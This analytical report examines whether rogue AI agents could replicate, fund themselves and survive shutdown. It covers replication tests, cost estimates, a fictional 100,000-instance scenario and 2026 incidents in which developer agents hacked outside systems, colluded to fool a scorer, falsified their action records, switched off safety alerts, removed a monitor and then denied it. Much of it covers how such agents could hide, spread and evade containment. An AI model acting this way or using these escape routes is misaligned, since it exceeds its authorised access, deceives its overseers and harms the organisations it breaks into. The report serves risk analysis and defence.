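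The essay's author expects the number of copies to level off and compares the result to an endemic virus. But the author also gives a 60% chance that an AI able to hide and resist shutdown would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of human control.

The critic mentioned in the first section thought this threat was overrated for AIs of roughly human ability. Such AIs would live at the fringes of society while people hunted them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The critic granted that their crimes might be hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for hardware.

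Another participant defended a narrower claim, that rogue AIs of about human ability might be hard to shut down completely even if the world tried. Many GPUs around the world are untracked. If an AI ran as dozens or hundreds of cells, and each could work out its own security, some might never be found, much as governments struggle to eliminate the last of an insurgency or a hacker network. But this participant expected the world to shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply, and did not claim that they could get even 5% of all GPUs or do great damage with these skills alone.

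The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the exchange runs together three claims:

- Some copy survives.
- The number of copies grows.
- The copies matter, because they do serious harm or gain real power.

The essay's most confident claim is that the copies would survive. The critic mostly denies that they would matter, and the defender of cells claims that they would survive but concedes that their growth would be limited. Gedeon, who worked on the essay, said in a comment that she was very unsure whether such an AI would stagnate or turn into something more, but expected it to be extremely difficult to shut down once someone had released it.

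They did disagree directly about one way a small population might matter. If governments slowed AI development, rogue AIs might overtake the companies that obeyed. One participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The critic replied that a world able to restrain the leading companies could also restrain rogue AIs, just as the United States and China could deal with North Korea's weapons if they first agreed to end their own arms race.

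Fraud meets all three conditions: it continues despite arrests, its reported losses grew in 2025, and it costs victims billions. One copy of an AI surviving on a forgotten computer would meet only the first. Its survival would disprove the premise that discovery could stop all of a rogue AI, but it would not show that the AI could match the fraud market's growth or scale.

### Weights, hardware and income

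Case B is the only one in which the AI or a thief has to get the weights past a developer's security, and the size of the weights makes this harder. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized open-weight model, take up about 119 gigabytes. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about AI agents that copy themselves, puts a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte.

An AI that can't take its weights might try to train a successor instead. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, teach a new model from its output. This took billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of GPU time, and the new model still acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers the method currently infeasible for large models.

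Running a copy is cheap if the model is small. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives rental prices of $1–2 an hour for the single A100 GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs, and $5–8 an hour for the two faster H100s that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs.

A dangerous population would cost far more. METR published a threat model for rogue replication in 2024, and some of its researchers doubted that agents with minimal skills would reach a dangerous scale. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, that scale is more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The table shows the rent for populations of different sizes and the number of frauds needed to cover it, at the first section's average of $39,000 per fraud.

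| Population | Rent per year | Average frauds per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Qwen3.6-27B | $9,000–18,000 | Less than one |
| One copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $44,000–70,000 | One or two |
| 100 cells, each with one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $4.4–7.0 million | 110–180 |
| 10,000 H100s | $220–350 million | 5,600–9,000 |

These figures assume that the AI keeps everything its victims lose, so it would actually need to commit more frauds than they suggest. Even so, the income of a modest criminal crew could pay for a hundred cells. Ten thousand H100s would cost four to seven times the $48.7 million that the Noida network took from all its American victims, and police caught that network.

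METR thought agents could raise the money. It estimated that 5% of the market in business email compromise, where criminals pose as an executive or a supplier by email, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, about enough to rent 10,000 H100s. But an AI with that share of a major category of fraud would attract the kind of police attention the critic had in mind.

Honest work would attract less attention, but it might not cover a rogue AI's hardware costs for long. Another commenter on the 2024 essay argued that a rogue AI can support itself by working only if customers pay more for the work than the hardware costs. Companies can run AI agents too, and they will rent more hardware for as long as this is profitable, which lowers the price of AI work and raises the price of hardware until little profit is left. A rogue AI has the extra expense of hiding, so it would be among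 the first to run out of money. Fraud is partly protected from this competition because legitimate companies stay out of it, though human criminals can use AI as well.

METR and Hintze also disagree about whether defenders would notice the hardware. METR judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert cybersecurity skills. Hintze argues that a current large model would be easy to detect if it tried to spread secretly, because it needs so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Neither measured how easily defenders could detect the hardware, and they may have different AIs in mind, since METR assumed expert skill at hiding and Hintze was writing about current models.

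### What the replication tests measured

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests measuring the skills an AI would need to replicate. The tests cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a model on new hardware, and keeping it running there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups.

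That score is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and an AI that gets caught after a failed attempt may not be able to make the rest. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will score above 50%.

AISI's overall measure of replication skills rose quickly, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it covers separate skills tested in controlled settings. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding in each of RepliBench's four areas and failures were independent, it would succeed in all four only about 13% of the time.

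In May 2026, researchers at Palisade, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested several of these steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy to answer requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% |
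| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to 7%. Refusals offer little protection in case C, though, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

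The highest score in the table is weak evidence about case B. Claude Opus 4.6 never copied itself, because Anthropic holds its weights. It installed a different company's model instead. That might be enough for an AI whose only goal is to keep some task going, but it wouldn't help one whose goal is to preserve itself.

The new copies could also attack other servers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, but each server had a different weakness, so the later ones may have been harder to attack. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and didn't intervene again.

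At a success rate of 9%, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce another. Growth therefore depends on how many suitable servers a copy can find and attack before someone removes it, and the tests didn't measure this. The researchers told the agent where each server was. They gave every server a suitable GPU and one simple weakness, left out defences such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They expect the main bottleneck would be finding real GPU servers that an AI can break into.

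Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations typically take ten days to notice an intruder, so Palisade's researchers argue that copies could multiply faster than people can respond. That is plausible only while the AI can still find poorly defended GPU servers. The ten-day figure covers break-ins of every kind, most of which are harder to notice than stolen GPU time.

None of Palisade's agents had to earn money or evade a defender. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes a little closer to facing a defender, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to free up resources. The agent works under a constant threat of termination, but the process doesn't investigate how the agent came back or change its methods to prevent another return.

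A model also has to try to replicate, and AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Other researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then took its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The AI needs some such motive to escape without a thief in case B, but in case C a person can tell the model to replicate.

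### Cells, and the difference between cases B and C

Separate cells would probably help a rogue AI less than they help insurgents, because cells that share weights might all come up with similar security plans. The AI could assign each cell a different plan, but the same model would have to find the flaws in all of them.

Insurgents and hackers can also recruit, but a rogue AI that lost every running copy would need people to bring it back, as another gang did for Emotet. People are much more likely to have its weights in case C.

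A network's size affects its survival at least as much as the separation between its cells. Suppose each fraud has a 1% chance of leading defenders to a cell. The hundred cells in the rent table would commit 110 to 180 frauds a year, so defenders would find one or two cells. If one discovery in ten were fatal to the whole network, it would have an 84% to 89% chance of lasting the year. A network with 10,000 H100s would lose 56 to 90 cells a year, and its chance of surviving would be below 1% unless discoveries became less likely to be fatal as it grew. These estimates exclude cells that defenders find through their hardware. The advocate of cells and the critic could therefore both be right, since a small network might last and a large one might not.

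The two cases also differ on each of the three claims:

| | Case B: a closed model on outside machines | Case C: an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Some copy survives | Possible, if defenders miss one and it can run again | Almost certain for the weights, but not for a particular agent |
| The number of copies grows | Difficult, because the most capable models need a lot of hardware | Easier, because small models are cheap and people can launch them |
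| The copies matter | Most likely soon after the escape, while few other models are as capable | Less likely for each copy, since defenders have better models |

The survival of open-weight models is weaker evidence that a rogue AI could survive than the essay suggests. Their weights would survive even if no copy went rogue, because thousands of people have downloaded them for ordinary reasons. If defenders removed every rogue copy, the AI would lose its accounts, its plans and its record of what it had done. Someone could download the same model the next day and tell it to commit fraud, but it would be a new agent following that person's instructions. The agent that defenders caught would be gone, although rogue AI would remain a public problem, as fraud does.

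Copies of a closed model can be hidden in fewer places, but defenders don't know how many, since a thief might have sold the weights to several buyers. If someone published the weights, case B would become case C, but with a much more capable model.

A surviving AI may also fail to improve. According to the essay, natural selection should make rogue AIs better at surviving, but Hintze points out that selection needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a weights file have none. A population that only copies its weights therefore can't evolve, however large it is. A copy could still train itself further, or people could improve it. The essay's author later said that the open-source community would be the main driver of such improvement.

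Developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it from that list in the 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. This fits the critic's view that researchers introduced ARA mainly because it was easy to measure, and that others later mistook it for a major threat in its own right. But developers lowered its priority while models were getting much better at replication.

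### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) imagines all three claims coming true. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. In this version, someone releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies to replicate, often with some starting cryptocurrency. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue instances.

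In the population Ånestrand describes, 70% of the copies earn income, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% try to cause destruction. Many of the earners send their profits to the people who launched them, but he counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore. Because so many unconnected people launch copies, this population is more like a criminal ecosystem than a single escaped AI.

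Governments in the scenario can't remove all the instances without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful ones first. The number of instances reaches about a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-year.

The population would have to double every two weeks to grow from 100 initial launches to 100,000 instances in about five months. Palisade's tests suggest that copying is quick enough. Money is a bigger obstacle. Even if every instance were as cheap to run as Qwen3.6-27B, 100,000 of them would cost $0.9–1.8 billion a year, or 5–10% of the fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025. States would pay for some instances, and other instances could steal hardware or do lawful work, but the total would still be hard to raise within months of the first launch.

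The scenario was roughly right about when models could replicate, since Palisade's open-weight models could do so against easy targets by May 2026. Its forecast of 100,000 instances looks much less accurate. *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, treats even a simpler kind of self-copying agent as a threat that has yet to emerge, and in November Hintze still described the secret spread of large models as a possibility. However, in a study quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months".

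None of these sources includes a count of rogue AIs, so they can't rule out a small population that nobody has noticed. A population of 100,000 would be much harder to miss. Even if hosting companies, banks and victims found only 1% of the instances each month, that would be a thousand cases, though they might mistake many for ordinary cybercrime.

Ånestrand also describes how discovery could help a rogue AI. In this fictional scenario, set in early 2027, instances of a stolen frontier model called Agent-2 rent hardware from cloud companies, and one company notices. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the model without compensation, so someone at the company copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2. The incentive is realistic, and acting on it would turn case B into case C just when someone could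 have stopped a copy.

### Agents that can change models

A rogue AI might not need to copy any weights to replicate. *Personality Self-Replicators* is mainly about agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026. Each agent is distinguished by a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that record things like its personality and instructions. The framework sends requests to a language model, which does the reasoning. To replicate, the agent copies its files to another server and starts the framework there. The files are more than two million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the server doesn't need a GPU.

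Such an agent would normally belong in case A, but it can switch to another company's model. This complicates the earlier point that a copy can't replace its weights and remain the same AI. If an AI's identity consists of its files and goals, it can replace its weights much as a criminal replaces a phone.

The replacement model may behave differently, though. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40. If an agent switches to another company's model, that model might refuse to carry out the agent's plans or might not be capable enough.

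*Personality Self-Replicators* describes four ways to stop these agents:

- Hosting companies can shut down their servers.
- AI companies can block their requests.
- Financial companies can cut off their money.
- Security researchers can find flaws in the framework that runs them.

Blocking the agent's access to models was especially promising in early 2026, because only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long periods, and few companies offered one. This gets harder as the number of suitable models grows. If five companies offer one and each has an independent 90% chance of blocking the agent, the chance that all five block it is only 59%. If an open-weight model is good enough, the agent can keep running even if every company blocks it, as long as it can find hardware or someone willing to host the model.

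A single flaw in a popular framework might disable all the rogue agents that rely on it, even if they use different models. But developers fix such frameworks quickly, which would protect rogue agents along with everyone else's.

These agents could also evolve more easily than copies of a weights file. In one of Hintze's experiments, tiny language models reproduced by writing out the program that trained the next generation. When the program was almost entirely working code, every copying error was fatal. When Hintze added comments that the computer ignored, one model made a harmless error in a comment and passed it on to all 20 of its offspring. An agent's personality files are more like the comments, since an agent can edit them and still work. Agents whose changes helped them spread would become more common.

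The essay predicts less harm from these agents than from models that copy their own weights. It compares the agents to computer viruses, which cause people to lose money, time and trust but don't threaten civilisation. The most likely harms are scams, spam and wasted computing power. An agent that caused none of these would be hard to notice, because it would look like any other web application that uses a language model.

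A varied population of these agents would come closer than any other kind of rogue AI to the failure tolerance of a criminal ecosystem. They could run on different models, use different hosts and follow different instructions, so few discoveries would threaten them all. But that variety would come from agents changing as they spread, and the survivors might have abandoned the first agent's goals. If so, the first agent would gain nothing from their success, just as an arrested fraudster gains nothing from the man who takes over his phone.

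## What developers did when they discovered unauthorised agents in 2026

Agents that can switch between models and hosts would be hard to shut down. A rogue AI should be easiest to stop in case A, where the model runs only on its developer's servers. The closest thing to a test of this case came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

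OpenAI's incident is the better documented. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and a research model that only a few employees used. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and break into a practice target through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

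For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

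Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

### Discoveries that stopped almost nothing

OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour three times before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw some agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

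On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service and knocked it offline, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

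The survival formula assumed that defenders remove any cell they discover. In June, developers discovered the agents and let them continue. If defenders acted on only half of their discoveries, p would effectively be 0.1 rather than 0.2, and a lone AI's chance of surviving a year would rise from 7% to 28%.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The June alert also came in time, but the staff who received it judged it harmless.

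### Who ended the attack

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's responders played no part in ending it. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every agent METR had identified as a central coordinator. METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Activity fell sharply after the coordinators disappeared, as it might in a criminal network that loses its brokers. But the agents had also failed to learn anything useful about the scoring program, so they may have had little reason to continue.

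Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. The company could reconstruct more than 17,000 events and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model powered it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

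OpenAI's own alert, about activity inside its systems, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and one completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So what agents leave on shared machines can help agents in later runs.

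On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. The agents' behaviour alone had not identified the model, but the same outside account appeared in both companies' evidence and connected the two investigations. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

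OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began. An AI trying to leave its developer's servers could do a lot in nine days if it could get its weights out.

### What OpenAI shut down

Soon after it discovered the agents' activity, on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test entirely, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, but restored a more limited way to run code fairly soon afterwards.

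By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had gone unnoticed because it handled little traffic.

This is the most complete shutdown in the 2026 incidents, and it supports the claim that a developer can stop every copy in case A. But OpenAI took ten days after the alert to find the last version, even though it was on OpenAI's own hardware and there was no sign that anyone was hiding it. OpenAI also moved the weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, so this report counts the shutdown as containment rather than eradication.

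The consequences for GPT-5.6 Sol were much milder. OpenAI stressed that the agents in the tests had lacked the commercial version's safeguards, and the incident did not affect the availability of its products. METR even used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the agents' records, though it acknowledged that it couldn't rule out the model lying about them.

There are good reasons to treat the two models differently, since the research model had done most of the damage and had no customers. A rogue AI running on a popular commercial model might survive discovery because withdrawing the model would cost the developer too much.

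OpenAI also slowed its work on new models. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

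OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had paused parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it.

The discovery didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a close relative of one of the models involved. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), 46 days after the alert. One of the internal models involved in the activity of 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages.

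OpenAI had tried to fix the behaviour first. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to measure whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its commercial safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. A company that can retrain a model this way may not need to withdraw it, but a perfect score on a test based on one known failure is little evidence that the model won't misbehave in other ways.

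### Searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins by models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the three affected organisations had noticed the break-ins at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

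The review missed a fourth break-in, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and kept collecting passwords until it reached the limit on how much text it could process (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records quickly, and it missed the batch containing this incident. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR.

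By then seven months had passed, and there was no run left to stop. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February without knowing that an early version of it had broken into a real system in January.

Tracing one copy from another should be easiest in case A, because the developer has records, but Anthropic's first search found only three of the four incidents now known. A fuller search covered 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The first search may have found less than three-quarters of all incidents, since both searches could have missed some.

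OpenAI also did not know everything its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. Outside investigators later identified ten more websites where OpenAI agents had left each other messages, including a chemistry teacher's site. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the survival model, e was well below 1 for months, even though OpenAI had most of the evidence on its own servers.

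### The September pause and what came after

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error during training to contact an outside chatbot. This time another AI model monitoring the training caught it. OpenAI responded by pausing training and internal use of its most advanced models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites over the summer. OpenAI may have stopped some work on the 20th and the rest later, or it may have stopped everything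 on the 20th and announced it five days later.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its rebuilt research environment. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI closed before restarting training without internet access.

On 3 October, two days after training resumed, an agent running on another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. It had been told not to send workplace chat messages and apparently took this to cover the alerts. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

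These cases matter more than their modest harm suggests, because a monitor caught the September incident. METR and Redwood Research also reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in October, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its commercial safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

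In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces any output, and is denied it if someone has stopped the job. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models stop too, and OpenAI planned to extend this rule to the others.

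OpenAI has deliberately built a single point of failure into its research systems. This should make s, the chance that defenders shut down the copies they have found, very high for an AI confined to those systems. But Control Room shortens only the time between a decision to shut agents down and the shutdown itself, and on 27 June the decision was to let the agents continue.

### How far each response went

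The responses differed in how late they came, how much they covered and how long they lasted:

| Discovery | Delay | What the company stopped | What it missed or left running | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | About a day after agents first took administrator control | Nothing | The whole run | None |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Nine days after agents first took administrator control | One internal service and the hacking tests | Agents were online again by 8 July | About two days for the tests |
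| OpenAI, 19–20 July | Eight to nine days after the attack began | Test runs, the research model's family and some training | One version until 29 July; GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, July and August | Up to seven months | Some tests and training | The first search missed one break-in | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Caught during training | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | GPT-6 Astra was in use again by 6 October | 11 days |

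OpenAI took longer to notice its agents in July than in June, and only the September discovery was clearly quicker, so there is only weak evidence that defenders were learning. OpenAI did not pause training of its most advanced models in June, but it did for at least two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and for 11 days in September. After both pauses, it resumed training under tighter controls.

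No discovery led the whole industry to pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training after its own incidents. But when OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September the heads of both companies had called for slower development, but each pause still applied only to the company that chose it. An agent able to switch to another developer's model could have kept working during any of these pauses.

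Governments also responded, though more slowly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Agents that were not trying to survive

The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score. They ran on OpenAI's hardware, had limited budgets and did not try to stay running after their tests ended. What happened to them is therefore not direct evidence about cases B and C, where a developer can't simply end the run.

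The agents also made little effort to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. An AI that put the same effort into deceiving OpenAI's staff might have gone undetected for longer than eight days.

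The companies' restraint may also be unusual. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), and OpenAI described its agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. A developer that believed its model was trying to escape might shut down far more, including models that earn it money. But if rogue deployments inside AI companies are becoming more robust, as METR predicted early in 2026, a later one might be harder to stop even if the developer were willing to go that far. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

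METR also found that some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little of their budget left and pressed them to take part. This doesn't show that an AI would accept deletion to help others, since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate and the volunteers were giving up only a test score. But if copies of a rogue AI cared as little about their individual prospects, the risk of being caught would do little to deter any one of them, unless it expected its discovery to get the others shut down too.

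## Whether companies and governments could coordinate a shutdown

Finding one copy of a rogue AI endangers the others only if somebody then shuts them down. In case A, the developer can do that alone. In cases B and C, the copies run on different companies' machines, often in different countries. Defenders of the argument from ordinary crime argue that these companies and their governments would never act together in time.

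The record on cybercrime points both ways. Telegram let Xinbi reopen, but eight countries worked together to seize Emotet's servers.

### Who can act at each stage

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the steps that computer security teams take after a break-in. Someone has to detect the AI, verify what is happening, contain it, eradicate it and then repair the damage. The table adds the decision to act as a separate stage, because OpenAI's staff detected their agents in June and let them carry on.

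| Stage | What has to happen | Who can do it in cases B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a crime, an odd bill or an unexpected program | Victims, banks, hosting companies, the developer |
| Verification | Investigators show that an AI is responsible, which model it runs on, and that nobody controls it | The developer, security companies, intelligence agencies |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders a shutdown and accepts the cost | Each company for its own machines, each government for machines on its territory |
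| Containment | Someone cuts the copies off from hardware, networks or power | Hosting companies, network operators, power companies |
| Eradication | Someone removes the last copy, including stored weights | Whoever owns each machine |
| Recovery | Services start again without the AI | All of them |

Few of the companies and governments involved can do much alone. A hosting company can switch off a machine but may not know that it should. The developer may recognise its own model but has no control over the machine. A government can give orders to both, but only inside its borders. In the survival model, s covers the decision, containment and eradication, so if each succeeds 80% of the time, s is about 0.5.

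Containing an AI becomes much more disruptive as it spreads. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down power and factories, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He expects few cases between the first two classes, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Decision-makers may therefore have no intermediate option between measures limited to one data centre and far more disruptive ones.

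The best time to act is just after an escape. Gruetzemacher calls this the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has got away but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Case B is in this window during its first days. If the AI could find enough weakly defended servers and copied itself as fast as Palisade's agents did, in an hour or less per copy, the window might close before anyone had verified the escape. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

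Gruetzemacher also describes a swarm of weaker agents spread across cloud servers and home devices. No single one is very capable, but they are hard to eradicate because they are so numerous and widely spread. This is closer to case C, and Class 1 measures might miss much of the swarm, since they work only on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

For accidents, such as AI agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. For a hostile AI, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that it worked. Requiring authorisation protects against false alarms, but it is slower, and a hostile AI can exploit the delay. Companies could make up some of the time by isolating suspicious systems without waiting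 for a government.

### Where officials stalled

RAND, an American public policy research organisation, has tried out the government's part of this sequence in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different participants. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the heads of government departments and had two hours to agree on advice for the president.

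The exercise began with an unexplained cyberattack. It had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

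Participants first struggled to determine who was behind the attack. They considered it an act of war if China was responsible and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. They thought the United States could hardly do both. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres is also a way to contain a rogue AI, so governments can start before full verification.

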